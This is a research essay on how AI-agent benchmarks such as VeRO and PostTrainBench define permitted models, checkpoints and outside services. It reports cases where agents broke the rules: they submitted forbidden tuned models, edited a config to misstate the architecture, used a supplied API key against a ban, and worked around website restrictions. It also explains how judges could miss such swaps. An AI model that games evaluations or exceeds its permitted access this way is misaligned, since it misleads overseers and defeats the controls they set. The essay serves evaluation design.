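The starting harness scored 29.7 out of 100. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised this to 46.3 and Claude Opus 4.8 raised it to 45.8. Both scores are close to the 47.5 achieved by a set of harnesses that human engineers built for the different kinds of task. Most of the gain came from search tasks, where GPT-5.6 Sol added 32.8 points, compared with 11.0 on general agent tasks and 3.2 on office work.

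The selected tasks are unusually sensitive to the harness, so a gain of 16.6 points overstates what the same work would bring on ordinary tasks. The selection may also favour certain optimisers. Three of the four models whose harnesses shaped it, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2, later took the top three places in the ranking. They may be the best optimisers, but the benchmark could also contain more of the tasks that respond to the kind of harness they write. Huang and colleagues ran each experiment only once, so small differences in the ranking mean little.

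They also repeated the test with two other target models. These are the results with GLM-5.2 as the optimiser:

| Target model | Starting harness | Optimised harness | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 13.9 | 29.2 | 15.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 29.7 | 43.5 | 13.8 |
| GLM-5.2 | 38.0 | 48.4 | 10.4 |

With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the starting model, optimising the harness adds 13.8 points, while switching to GLM-5.2 adds 8.3. With the weaker Qwen model, optimisation adds 15.3 points and the switch to GLM-5.2 adds 24.1. The optimiser and tasks are the same in both cases, so which change looks larger depends on how far the starting model is behind GLM-5.2.

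The lift also falls as the target model gets stronger, so a reported lift means little unless the report names the target model. Comparisons between optimisers may hold up better across target models. GLM-5.2 outscored Qwen3.7-Max, the other optimiser in this test, on all three target models, by 1.3, 2.0 and 5.7 points.

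## Which models the agent may use

Lift depends so heavily on the target model that any study of optimisers has to name that model precisely. The rule "The agent must run on GPT-4.1 mini" doesn't specify whether a helper inside the agent may run on a different model, which version is meant if the vendor has released more than one under that name, or whether a copy with extra training counts as the same model.

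### Which roles a model rule covers

An improvement run can involve four or more models. Besides the target model and the optimiser's own model, it may use helper models for side jobs inside the target agent, such as summarising a web page or checking a draft answer. It may also use a grader model to mark answers that ordinary code can't mark, such as short stories.

For everything inside the target agent, the simplest exact rule is one about calls:

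$$\text{calls}(\mathbf{A}, x) \subseteq P \quad \text{for every task } x$$

The set $\text{calls}(\mathbf{A}, x)$ contains the checkpoints to which the agent $\mathbf{A}$ sends requests while it works on task $x$, and $P$ is the set of permitted checkpoints. Every checkpoint in $\text{calls}(\mathbf{A}, x)$ must belong to $P$. If $P$ contains only GPT-4.1 mini, an agent with a fact-checking helper on Claude breaks this rule, even though its main model never changed. The rule has to hold for every task, because an agent could send easy questions to GPT-4.1 mini and hard ones to a stronger model, and a spot check on a few easy questions would miss the violation.

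Ursekar and colleagues write "permitted model checkpoints" in the plural, so $P$ may have several members. A company might permit a cheap model for reading documents and a better one for replying to customers. The optimiser can then choose which model handles each call, and some of its lift will come from that choice. In the main VeRO study $P$ had only one member, so the optimiser had no such choice.

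The optimiser's model normally stays outside $P$, because the study compares optimisers. The grader needs a separate rule. In PostTrainBench, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini grades the writing and health tests, and for writing it compares each answer with one from Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba. If a more lenient grader replaced GPT-5 mini halfway through a study, scores would rise even though no optimiser had improved.

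Researchers separated these roles before VeRO. RE-Bench, a 2024 set of machine-learning research tasks from the evaluation group METR, includes one in which the agent builds a harness around GPT-3.5 to solve programming-contest problems in Rust. GPT-3.5 was already an old, weak model in 2024, so a good harness could improve its results considerably. The harness had to be restricted to GPT-3.5, because an agent that answered the problems with its own, stronger model could have scored well without building a useful harness.

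### Family, version or exact weights

A rule can specify a family of models, a version, or an exact set of weights. A family name is usually too imprecise. For example, "GPT-4.1" could mean the full model or mini, and the unedited VeRO shop agent scored 0.55 on the full model and 0.38 on mini.

A vendor's product name is a narrower limit, but the vendor can change which model it refers to. Vendors often offer an undated name that points to whichever version they currently recommend. OpenAI has pointed the name `gpt-3.5-turbo` at several dated versions in turn, including `gpt-3.5-turbo-0125`. An agent that uses the undated name can therefore score differently in June than in March, even if nobody has edited the agent. If the vendor switched versions during a search, the researchers would wrongly attribute the resulting rise or fall in score to the optimiser.

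A dated model name is much better, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will stay the same or remain available. The weights stay on the vendor's computers, and the vendor can change the software that runs them or withdraw the version. Ursekar and colleagues package every target agent with a lockfile, a list that pins the exact version of each software library, so that anyone can evaluate an old version of the agent again under the same conditions. The lockfile doesn't cover the vendor's model. One precaution is to rerun the starting agent on the same day as the improved one, so that if the vendor has changed something, the change affects both scores.

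When a model's weights are downloadable, researchers can specify exactly which version the agent may use by recording a hash of the files, a short fingerprint that changes if even one number in them changes. The model's name on Hugging Face, where most developers publish open models, doesn't identify an exact version, because the owner can upload new files under the same name.

Names of open models can also mislead in a more ordinary way. PostTrainBench gives the optimiser a base model and forbids the version that the maker has already tuned to follow instructions. These are the four pairs:

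| Base model that the optimiser receives | Maker's tuned version |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Qwen3-1.7B |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-4B |
| SmolLM3-3B-Base | SmolLM3-3B |
| Gemma-3-4B-PT | Gemma-3-4B-IT |

In three of the four pairs, the forbidden model has the shorter name. Rank and colleagues write "Qwen3-1.7B" for the base model in the body of their paper and give the full names in an appendix. Read literally, a rule that used the short form would refer to the wrong checkpoint.

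### PostTrainBench's design

PostTrainBench combines these four base models with seven benchmarks for a total of 28 jobs, each with ten hours on one H100. The optimiser has unrestricted internet access but no starter code, no training data and nobody to ask for help. Rank and colleagues ran the leading coding agents three times on every job, using the harness that each model's maker supplies. They ran the other combinations of model and harness only once because of the cost. A full set of 28 jobs with Claude Opus 4.6 cost between $600 and $750 in model fees, and renting the processors could add as much as $840.

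In one run, the optimiser, Claude Opus 4.5, had to train Gemma-3-4B-PT for HumanEval, a test of writing short Python functions. The base model solved none of the first 20 problems. The optimiser wrote a training script, including a filter to remove test problems from the data, and started training on 203,178 examples. After nearly six hours, the job hit a time limit with training 38% complete. The optimiser then cut the data to 20,000 examples and got a model that solved 28.7% of the problems. It used the remaining time for two passes over 30,000 examples, and the final model solved 37.3%. The run took 9 hours and 20 minutes and cost $4.62 in model fees.

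Since the target model has to change in PostTrainBench, a rule about calls would be no use. Its model rule is about descent:

$$\theta_0 = \theta_{\text{base}}, \qquad \theta_{k+1} = U_k(\theta_k, D_k), \qquad \theta_{\text{submitted}} \in \{\theta_1, \theta_2, \dots\}$$

$\theta_{\text{base}}$ stands for the weights of the given model, $D_k$ for the data in the $k$-th round of training, and $U_k$ for the training procedure, which the optimiser must run itself. The submitted weights must result from an unbroken series of these rounds starting from $\theta_{\text{base}}$.

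### What a forbidden download is worth

The table gives Rank and colleagues' results from March 2026, averaged over the four base models. Claude Opus 4.6 was the best optimiser.

| Benchmark | Base model | Trained by Claude Opus 4.6 | Maker's tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL (calling software functions) | 1.5 | 75.9 | 85.0 |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 20.4 | 41.0 | 87.0 |
| HumanEval (Python functions) | 12.8 | 24.7 | 71.5 |
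| GPQA (difficult science questions) | 8.5 | 25.5 | 36.2 |
| HealthBench-Easy (health advice) | 9.5 | 18.8 | 43.3 |
| ArenaHard-Writing (creative writing) | 1.3 | 7.8 | 70.2 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 1.7 | 5.0 | 29.2 |
| Weighted average | 7.5 | 23.2 | 51.1 |

An optimiser that broke the rule by submitting the maker's version on every job would gain 43.6 points over the base models. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 15.7 points with up to ten hours of work on each job.

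The weights in the average also make it possible to price a single violation. Rank and colleagues weight each benchmark $i$ by

$$\hat{w}_i = \frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j}, \qquad w_i = \frac{1}{s_i^{\text{tuned}} - s_i^{\text{base}}}$$

where $s_i^{\text{tuned}}$ and $s_i^{\text{base}}$ are the average scores of the makers' versions and of the base models. Swapping in the makers' versions on benchmark $i$ raises that benchmark's score by exactly the difference in the denominator, so the difference cancels and every benchmark contributes the same amount, about 6.2 points, to the overall score. For AIME, for instance, the weight is 0.2265 and the difference is 27.5 points. For BFCL, the weight is 0.0746 and the difference is 83.5.

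Each benchmark has four base models, so swapping the model in one job raises the score by about 1.6 points on average, compared with keeping the original. First and second place in the March ranking were also 1.6 points apart, so one unnoticed swap could decide the order of two optimisers that had run each job once.

Much of the gain over the base models doesn't require deep knowledge of training. Base models often know an answer but give it in the wrong format. When Rank and colleagues showed the base models a few worked examples, without training them, the average score rose from 7.5 to 18.1. They expect optimisers to reach about 30 fairly easily by teaching format and instruction-following, but expect going from 30 to 50 to be much harder.

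On narrow tasks, the tuned models that agents are forbidden to download can score lower than the ones agents train themselves. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B to 89% on BFCL, while Google's own tuned version scored 67%. Agent-trained SmolLM3-3B reached 91%, compared with 84% for Hugging Face's version, and agent-trained Gemma scored 33% on GPQA, compared with 31% for Google's. Google and Hugging Face had to produce models for general use, whereas the agents could sacrifice all other abilities to improve on one benchmark.

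The best agent's score has risen since March, to 27.9% in the version of the paper that Rank and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026. The makers' versions still score 51.1%. Optimisers with more support have come closer on part of the benchmark. In *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI*, Lim, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 an experiment journal, a library of training recipes and a second agent to diagnose its checkpoints. On three of the benchmarks, with Qwen3-1.7B-Base and four A800 processors, Claude closed 75.1% of the gap to Alibaba's tuned version, up from 48.6% without the support. It scored 62.8% on HumanEval, against 66.5% for the tuned version, but was far behind on AIME. An agent therefore has much less to gain from downloading a tuned version for some tasks than for others.

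### How agents have treated the rule

Rank and colleagues report that in an early version of the benchmark, which had a simpler prompt, Claude downloaded an already tuned model instead of training the base model. The researchers then rewrote the prompt and added an LLM judge to inspect each run.

In another run, Claude noticed that the tuned Qwen3-1.7B was good at calling functions and considered using it. It then reread its instructions, which named Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and concluded, "So I must use the BASE model." The similar names may have contributed to Claude almost choosing the wrong model, and the full name in the prompt prevented the mistake.

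In the third case, Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, tried several times to train Qwen3-1.7B-Base but got only garbled output, so it submitted Alibaba's tuned version instead. It wrote in a code comment that since all attempts had failed, "we'll use the instruct model as our final submission." The judge found no other substitution in the extended evaluation, where breaches of the rule on test data were far more common.

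Kimi did nothing to hide the swap, so the case isn't evidence that a judge would catch a careful one. It does show a weakness in the scoring. A run that the judge flags gets the base model's score. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* describes the official calculation as giving that same score to an honest submission that does worse than the base model. An optimiser whose training has failed therefore loses no points by submitting the forbidden model, and it gets the tuned model's score if the judge misses the swap. PostTrainBench-Lite, a version of the benchmark in the same paper, gives 0 for matching the base model and 1 for matching or beating the maker's version, so an undetected download of the maker's version would score 1.

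A fourth run raises the question of what counts as a checkpoint. Gemini 3 Pro trained SmolLM3-3B for the writing test with a different chat template (the format that marks where each speaker's turn begins and ends) from the one in the evaluation. The rules forbade changing the evaluation's templates, so Gemini edited the trained model's configuration file to declare a Qwen architecture, which made the evaluation script apply the template used in training. It disclosed this in its final message. The weights descended from the right base model, as the rule on descent requires, but the configuration file named a false architecture. To exclude this, a model rule has to cover the configuration files that come with the weights.

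### Checkpoints that the optimiser makes or borrows

Rank and colleagues let the optimiser continue from a checkpoint it trained earlier in the run, or from later checkpoints trained from that one. In VeRO, Ursekar and colleagues require the software around the optimiser to prevent any change of checkpoint, including a switch to a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini. Each rule follows from what the study measures. A study of training has to let the optimiser produce new weights, but in a study of harness design, gains from training would be as misleading as gains from a stronger model.

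The instructions for PostTrainBench's judge require it to accept a derivative of the base model only if the optimiser did the fine-tuning itself, which in the notation above means running every $U_k$. If descent from Qwen3-1.7B-Base were enough, the optimiser could submit Alibaba's tuned Qwen3-1.7B or any of the many variants that other people have published. The same principle would exclude a checkpoint that the optimiser had saved from an earlier run, since the ten hours are supposed to cover all the training.

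People often merge two models with the same architecture by averaging their weights, and the result can combine the strengths of both. An optimiser could merge its own weak checkpoint with the maker's tuned one and submit a file that matches neither. The judge's instructions don't mention merging, but they forbid the optimiser from fine-tuning or submitting an outside model, or examining its internals. Merging probably counts as examining internals, because it requires reading the outside model's weights. A clearer rule would require every change to the base model's weights to come from training that the optimiser ran on permitted data.

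### Learning from a stronger model

In distillation, a weaker model trains on a stronger model's answers. The weaker model can gain much of the stronger one's ability this way, but it still descends from its own base model because no weights pass between them. Rank and colleagues treat distillation as legitimate and expect that optimisers will need it, reinforcement learning or some new method to match the makers' versions. The judge's instructions allow the optimiser to download and run other models, and do not ban training on their output. A separate rule, which limits a service rather than a model, forbids using the benchmark's OpenAI key for this purpose.

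The optimiser's prompt forbids downloading the maker's tuned version of the base model, but the judge's instructions allow downloading any model to look at or run. If an optimiser used the tuned model, Qwen3-1.7B, as a teacher by training the base model on thousands of its answers, it would be disobeying its prompt, but the judge would have no clear grounds to flag it.

A complete ban on distillation would be hard to apply, because public training data contains a great deal of text written by models. In the HumanEval run described above, Claude Opus 4.5 searched for the Magicoder OSS-Instruct data, a set of programming exercises written by GPT-3.5. It would be odd to permit that dataset but forbid the optimiser to produce a similar one. The rule should depend on the study's purpose. If researchers want to know whether an agent can carry out post-training as engineers do, they should permit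 teacher models, since engineers use them. To test whether a system can improve itself without help from a more capable one, they must limit teachers to models no stronger than the system.

The optimiser can also teach the model it is improving. When Claude Opus 4.5 trained Gemma-3-4B for health advice, it made up patients' questions, such as one about headaches lasting several days, and wrote suitable answers. Rank and colleagues describe this but don't list it among the violations. Similarly, in VeRO a strong optimiser can write what it knows into the prompts of an agent that runs on GPT-4.1 mini. If the optimiser is allowed to change anything, it must be allowed to do this, because Ursekar and colleagues found that optimisers mostly changed prompts, and a good prompt consists of knowledge that the target model lacked or failed to use.

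It still makes sense to let Claude write the prompt but not let the finished agent call Claude. Help written in advance covers only what the optimiser foresaw. The optimiser can write general instructions for handling returns, but it can't write answers to questions it has never seen, whereas a live call to Claude could answer each one as it came up. Held-out tasks therefore show how far the written knowledge extends. The distinction is weaker in a very small domain, such as the simulated household that Ding and colleagues studied, where a table of 47 kinds of object was enough to replace the model entirely.

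Even when such help is legitimate, it affects what the score measures. An optimiser that knows more medicine will write better training examples, even if it is no better at training models. Researchers who want to compare only skill at training could give every optimiser the same fixed data, but the comparison would then leave out finding or making good data, which is a large part of the job in practice.

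### More computation from a permitted model

VeRO allows an agent on GPT-4.1 mini to ask the model the same question twenty times and take the majority answer. Every call goes to the permitted checkpoint, so the agent obeys the model rule. It also stays within VeRO's evaluation budget, which limits how many times the target agent attempts a task but not how many calls it makes during an attempt. The model rule was not meant to cover repeated calls, and extending it to do so (by permitting only one call per task, for example) would exclude most useful agents. Repeated calls should instead be handled by a separate limit on tokens, money or time per task, or by a control like that of Ding and colleagues, who give the starting harness as much computation as the optimised one.

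PostTrainBench almost completely prevents the optimiser from raising scores by changing how the model is queried. The optimiser submits weights, and a fixed script runs the evaluation. On HumanEval, only the first answer to each problem counts. The optimiser can still train the model to reason at greater length within a single answer, but this changes the model itself and is a fair result of post-training.

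A rule that names only the checkpoint also does not restrict reasoning effort. Many recent models have a setting for how much they reason before they answer, and the weights are the same at every level. In Rank and colleagues' ranking, the optimiser GPT-5.3 Codex placed seventh at high effort, with a score of 17.8, and fourteenth at medium effort, with a score of 13.8. High effort used 2.8 times as many tokens and nearly doubled the running time.

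More reasoning effort doesn't always improve results. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7 at medium effort, 17.2 at high and 15.5 at low. Rank and colleagues think the longer reasoning at high effort filled the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can attend to at once. The model then had to summarise its history more often and may have lost useful details.

Lim and colleagues found another kind of limit, where extra tokens brought little further improvement. Their supported optimiser used between 1.8 and 9.2 times as many tokens as the same model working alone. On GSM8K, about 90% of the improvement came in the first half of its token use, and the last 11 million tokens or so added 2.1 points. On AIME, roughly 14 million extra tokens brought one more correct answer, which could be chance. The two setups differed in support as well as token count, so the comparison doesn't isolate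 the effect of computation. But an analysis of 1,338 PostTrainBench runs suggests why extra tokens stop helping. Of 3,557 pairs of consecutive training attempts, only 74 involved a change of strategy, such as a different training method or source of data. In the rest, the optimiser adjusted details of the plan it had started with.

These figures all concern the optimiser's effort. The target model's effort setting can account for part of the improvement, so a comparison of harnesses should either hold it constant or report it with the model's name. VeRO's Resources Only configuration lets the optimiser change parameters as well as prompts, which could in principle include the effort setting. A company might reasonably let the optimiser choose this setting, within limits on cost and waiting time, because finding the cheapest one that works is useful.

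### Helper agents on another model

A helper that runs on another model breaks the rule if it is part of the target agent, but not if it belongs to the optimiser. In VeRO's Orchestrator configurations, the optimiser hands the coding to sub-agents. These stop working when the search ends, and the finished agent on GPT-4.1 mini has no access to them. A helper inside the target agent works on the test questions, so the rule about calls applies to it, even if it appears in the code only as a tool called "ask an expert". The main VeRO study permits only GPT-4.1 mini in the target agent, which excludes a helper on Claude.

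The rule must also cover small helper models, or it can't be applied consistently. An embedding model, which turns text into numbers so that the agent can search for similar passages, can't answer a question by itself, but a better one will still raise the score. The simplest solution is to list each helper model in $P$ with the job it may do. An optimiser may then use the listed embedding model for search but can't add a general-purpose model by classing it as a helper.

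In PostTrainBench, the submitted checkpoint has no access to other models, so only the optimiser can have helpers. When Lim and colleagues removed the agent that diagnosed checkpoints but kept the journal and the training recipes, the average score on the three benchmarks fell from 48.6 to 38.0. The optimiser had followed all 22 of that agent's suggestions about details and none of its 21 suggestions about changing strategy. A result obtained with such a helper should be credited to both agents, since a ranking that lists only the main optimiser's model would overstate what that model achieves alone by about ten points.

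## Which outside services the agent may call

An API defines the requests that one program can send to another and the form of the replies. An agent that runs on GPT-4.1 mini sends each request to an OpenAI address with an access key, the model's name and the text to process. OpenAI checks the key, runs the model on its own computers, returns the answer and bills the owner of the key. Search engines and shops' order systems work in much the same way.

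Enforcing a rule about which checkpoints an agent may use requires knowing which model answers each request, and for many services only the company that runs them knows. Suppose an optimiser adds a call to a fact-checking service but doesn't change the line that names GPT-4.1 mini. If the service uses a stronger model to write its replies, the agent has broken the rule, but the code shows only the service's address. A service that hosts the benchmark's answers can also invalidate the result, even if it uses no model.

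The restrictions therefore need a list of permitted services as well as a list of permitted models. Any service not on the list must be blocked, because a list of banned services would go out of date as soon as someone uploaded a new copy of the test.

### Calls during the search and calls afterwards

The optimiser calls services while it works, and the finished agent calls services when it runs. Each needs its own limit:

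$$\text{services}(S) \subseteq W_{\text{search}}, \qquad \text{services}(\mathbf{A}, x) \subseteq W_{\text{run}} \quad \text{for every task } x$$

Here $\text{services}(S)$ is the set of services the optimiser contacts during the search, and $\text{services}(\mathbf{A}, x)$ is the set the agent contacts while it works on task $x$. The two allowlists are $W_{\text{search}}$ and $W_{\text{run}}$.

The lists differ because the optimiser and the finished shop agent do different jobs. The optimiser has to reach its own model and benefits from reading software documentation, and the shop agent needs neither. The shop agent has to reach the order system, but an optimiser with that access might issue real refunds while testing half-finished code. In PostTrainBench, $W_{\text{run}}$ is empty because the optimiser submits a file of weights that makes no calls, so only the optimiser's access matters.

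Test answers can leak through the web access of either the optimiser or the finished agent, so blocking one route leaves the other open. An optimiser with web access can find the answers and write them into the agent's prompt, and the finished agent then scores well without web access. If only the finished agent has web access, the optimiser can add a web search step without seeing any answers, and the agent may come across a copy of the test while it runs.

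The evaluation code also makes calls, for example to a grader model. These calls belong on a third list, because neither the optimiser nor the agent has a legitimate reason to contact the grader except by asking for a score.

### Model APIs, the web, repositories and package registries

The VeRO target agents need a model API to run, so the rule on outside services has to allow one. It has to specify the model as well as the address, because OpenAI serves GPT-4.1 mini and the stronger GPT-4.1 from the same address, and only the model name in the request differs. Several providers, including OpenAI, also let callers turn on web search in a request, and the search then runs on the provider's side. An agent blocked from every search engine could still search the web this way, so the rule has to cover these options too.

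An optimiser with a key to the target model can also run the target agent in its own script any number of times, getting evaluations that don't count towards the budget $B$.

Research agents need search and web pages, and a better search tool can produce a large and legitimate gain. In one VeRO case study, Ursekar and colleagues started from a minimal research agent whose web search returned three results. In the best of 16 runs, the optimiser added Wikipedia search and improved error handling. Accuracy rose from 19.5% to 31.0% on GAIA, from 54.7% to 65.2% on FACTS and from 68.9% to 82.2% on SimpleQA. The new FACTS score matched the starting score of the study's more sophisticated agent, which had used Wikipedia from the start. If some optimisers in a comparison were not free to add Wikipedia, part of such a gain would reflect access rather than skill.

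An agent that can search the web may raise its score unfairly by finding the benchmark's published answers. The benchmark tests whether the agent can look up facts, so finding an answer in a Wikipedia article is legitimate, but finding it in a copy of the benchmark is cheating. Both pages may appear in the same search results, so a rule about which services the agent may call can't separate them.

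VeRO is exposed to this problem. All five tasks in its main study come from public datasets, and Ursekar and colleagues released their exact split into training and test tasks with the code. For GAIA, whose makers keep the official test set private, the held-out tasks are the 87 in the published validation set. The optimiser's standard tools included web search and a page and PDF fetcher. Ursekar and colleagues acknowledge that an optimiser could copy answers from public replicas into the agent's code, and that they have no guard against it. They don't report a case of this happening.

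**Model and data repositories.** An optimiser that trains a model needs data, and in PostTrainBench most optimisers took suitable public datasets from Hugging Face. The site also hosts the model makers' own tuned models and the test sets, and an optimiser can easily take test data by mistake. The data for BFCL, a function-calling benchmark, has a subset labelled "train" that contains the evaluation questions. Rank and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 Codex Max often failed to recognise this and trained three of the four base models on the test questions.

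A dataset can also contain test material under another name. Claude Opus 4.6 loaded a public collection of programming exercises that included problems derived from HumanEval. An allowlist that permits "Hugging Face" is therefore too broad. It should name specific versions of individual datasets that someone has compared with the test. An optimiser that only edits a harness seldom needs this kind of service.

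**Package registries.** A registry such as PyPI, the main one for Python, distributes software libraries. An agent that reads spreadsheets or PDFs needs suitable libraries, and writing them from scratch would waste search time. But a package can contain any file. A benchmark's own package may include its tasks and expected answers, and other packages include small models or code that contacts an outside service. Many packages can also run code during installation. A safe rule permits only named packages in fixed versions and forbids the finished agent from installing anything while it runs.

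### The OpenAI key in PostTrainBench

A service rule in PostTrainBench failed because of an OpenAI key that the optimisers needed for a legitimate purpose. The benchmark's writing and health tests, which make up 8 of its 28 jobs, need GPT-5 mini as a grader. Optimisers may score their models as they work, so the researchers put the key on the optimiser's machine for the evaluation script to use.

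Anyone who can read the OpenAI API key provided for evaluation can also use it for other requests, such as asking a model to write training examples. To prevent this, Rank and colleagues added a notice to the evaluation script that forbade using the API "for anything but this evaluation script". They report that the notice made this misuse much less common but didn't end it, though they give no before-and-after figures.

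In one reported case, GPT-5.1 Codex Max was training Qwen3-4B-Base for a writing test. About two and a half hours into the run, it noted that generating data with the OpenAI API was disallowed and decided to use filtered public datasets. Several rounds of training then produced models that wrote garbled text. Around hour seven, with three hours left, it considered using the API to generate 200 to 500 writing prompts and responses in several languages. It then ran a script that did so with GPT-4o mini, and it didn't mention the ban again.

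Rank and colleagues think the ban had probably dropped out of the model's context window. This is a conjecture, although they state it as fact in the discussion at the end of their paper. It is plausible because runs by this model at its default setting averaged about 964,000 tokens and its context window holds 400,000, so earlier material may well have dropped out. The main prompt lists the other rules but not this one, which the agent would have seen when it read the script.

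But after hours of failure, an agent might also disregard a rule it still remembers. Kimi K2.5 submitted a forbidden model in similar circumstances, even though it had named the model it should have trained in its own comment. Repeating the ban every time the agent asks for a score would help show whether it forgets the rule or disregards it. If breaches stopped, forgetting would be the likelier cause. Rank and colleagues report no such test.

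In this case the researchers had supplied the API key themselves, although the abstract of the ICML version of Rank and colleagues' paper refers to agents using "found API keys", which may suggest that the agents had searched for credentials.

The rules let the optimiser train on other models' answers, but not on examples written by GPT-4o mini. One good reason for this exception is computing power. An optimiser that downloads an open model as a teacher has to run it on its single H100, within its ten hours. GPT-4o mini runs on OpenAI's computers, so every example it writes uses computation beyond that limit, and the researchers pay for it.

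A key restricted to the grader's model, GPT-5 mini, would have blocked the agent's call to GPT-4o mini, but the agent could still have used GPT-5 mini to write the stories. To prevent that, the grader has to run where the optimiser can't reach it, so that the optimiser submits a model and receives a score. The misuse might also have gone undetected, because the instructions for PostTrainBench's judge require one verdict on test data and one on forbidden models, and neither covers misuse of the key.

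Many other evaluations are open to the same problem. Rogge (*Evaluating agents on the Hub*, 2026) notes that running a modern agent benchmark usually takes "a handful of API keys" and that grading may need an LLM judge. An agent can use any service whose key is on the machine where it works, whether or not the rules mention that service.

### Software kits

An SDK (software development kit) is a library that handles the routine parts of building on a service, such as sending requests, retrying failed ones and describing tools to the model. VeRO runs its optimisers on two such kits, OpenAI's Agents SDK for its own coding agent and Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK for Claude Code. The SDK requirements in $r$ apply to the target agent, and a typical one would require the optimiser to keep the SDK that agent already uses.

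Companies have practical reasons for such a rule. Their engineers know the kit and will have to maintain the agent, and their logging and security checks may depend on the kit. If an optimiser replaced it with hand-written requests, the agent might score slightly better, but its calls might no longer appear in the logs. Missing logs would also be a problem in a study, because the optimiser and the researchers both rely on complete traces.

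An agent limited to one company's kit can still use another company's model. The quick-start example that Ursekar and colleagues publish with the VeRO code runs Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 through OpenAI's kit. The model is written as `anthropic/claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929`, with the provider's name before the slash. Changing that string can send the agent's data to a different company, so the list of permitted services has to name providers even if the kit is fixed.

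PostTrainBench has a related rule about packages. Optimisers may install any package for their experiments, but the final model must run with the packages that were on the machine at the start, so a submission cannot depend on software that the evaluation lacks.

### Contracts, data, cost and outages

A company's contracts and rules on where data may go often determine which services an agent may call before anyone considers optimising it. An optimiser can break these rules without changing the model. The VeRO code includes a target agent, `pharma_summarizer`, that summarises documents. If a drug company used such an agent on unpublished trial results, an optimiser might improve the summaries by having the agent look up unfamiliar terms on the web, and the search queries could reveal what the company was testing.

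The cost of a service is easy to underestimate during an optimisation search. Suppose an optimiser adds five web searches per question at one cent each. This would add $40 over the 800 runs in one of the larger VeRO searches, but $5,000 a month for a company that answers 100,000 questions a month. In VeRO's study of terminal tasks, the optimiser's own calls cost only $2.41 to $3.13 per optimisation search, compared with about $180 for each full evaluation of the target agent.

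Each added service can also fail. If an agent needs $n$ services for every task and each works independently with probability $a$, all of them work with probability $a^n$. With four services that are each available 99.5% of the time, this is about 98%, so about one task in fifty is affected by an outage. A harness can retry or do without the missing service, but then the optimiser has to use some of its evaluations on handling outages.

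Unstable services also make the measurements less reliable. Several VeRO target agents use Wikipedia or web search, and Ursekar and colleagues list changing results and outages among the things they didn't control. Let $q(\mathbf{A}, w)$ be the average score of agent $\mathbf{A}$ when the outside services are in state $w$. If researchers measure the starting agent in state $w_1$ and the improved agent later, in state $w_2$, the apparent lift is

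$$q(\mathbf{A}^+, w_2) - q(\mathbf{A}^{\text{base}}, w_1) = \underbrace{q(\mathbf{A}^+, w_2) - q(\mathbf{A}^{\text{base}}, w_2)}_{\text{effect of the edits}} + \underbrace{q(\mathbf{A}^{\text{base}}, w_2) - q(\mathbf{A}^{\text{base}}, w_1)}_{\text{change in the services}}$$

SimpleQA has 80 test questions in VeRO, so an outage that spoils four of them lowers the score by 5 points. The best configuration raised the score on that task by an average of 13 points. Running both agents on the same day guards against changes in the vendor's model and also makes the second term smaller. Serving both agents from the same saved copy of the web removes that term, and Ursekar and colleagues suggest saved copies as a remedy.

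### The open web or a closed copy

PostTrainBench lets agents use the web because Rank and colleagues wanted to see whether agents can do the whole job of post-training, including finding methods and data. An agent limited to a folder of selected papers and datasets would have an easier task, since someone else would have done the selecting, and its score would be a weaker guide to how well it would perform in a company.

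Live web access makes the setting more realistic but harder to supervise. Nobody can list in advance every page that contains a test answer, and a judge who reads the code afterwards may not recognise a copied question. An agent on the live web can also affect other people's systems. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases, with minimal real-world impact, in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites or worked around restrictions. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic has cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

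A closed copy is cleaner, but it can unfairly penalise an improved agent. The simplest method is to record every page the starting agent requests and replay those pages later. An improved agent will probably send the search engine different queries, which the recording can't answer, so the more the optimiser improves the searches, the more often they would return nothing. A complete collection with its own search engine, such as all of Wikipedia on a certain date, avoids this because it can answer any query. It can still contain leaked answers, but researchers can search a fixed collection for the test questions, which they can't do with the whole web.

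Some tasks don't require a decision about which outside services to allow. The retail part of TAU-Bench simulates a shop, so the agent's tools work on an invented database and need no live site.

A closed copy seems the better default for comparing optimisers, since everything except the optimiser should stay constant. Testing whether agents can do research unaided requires open web access, and the researchers have to set aside resources to check what the agents did there. A company can search for an agent using the closed copy, then test the chosen agent on live services before customers use it.

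### An allowlist for a question-answering agent

Suppose researchers want to compare optimisers on an agent that answers short factual questions. It runs on GPT-4.1 mini and can look things up in Wikipedia, like the VeRO starting agent for SimpleQA. The optimisers run on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and a separate model grades the answers. The allowlist might look like this:

| Service | Optimiser, during the search | Finished agent, when it runs |
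|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini, one dated version, built-in web search off | Only through counted evaluations | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Yes | No |
| Wikipedia, saved copy from a stated date | Yes | Yes, the same copy |
| Documentation for Python and the agent's SDK, saved copy | Yes | No |
| Python packages on a fixed list, in fixed versions | May add them to the agent | May use them but not install more |
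| Grader model | No, receives scores only | No |
| Everything else, including live search and Hugging Face | No | No |

Most useful edits need only the services on this list. The optimiser can make the agent search Wikipedia three times with different wording, read whole articles instead of summaries, or ask GPT-4.1 mini to check a draft answer against the article. It can't add a commercial search engine or have the finished agent ask Claude about difficult questions.

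The list also rules out some good ideas. An optimiser might notice that many of the failed questions concern Japanese towns and propose a translation service so that the agent can read Japanese articles. That could improve the agent, but the service may run on a large language model that would answer the question while translating. The list permits GPT-4.1 mini, so the optimiser could use that to translate instead. If that works badly, the researchers can add a particular translation service to the list, but they then have to rerun the other optimisers with the same access.

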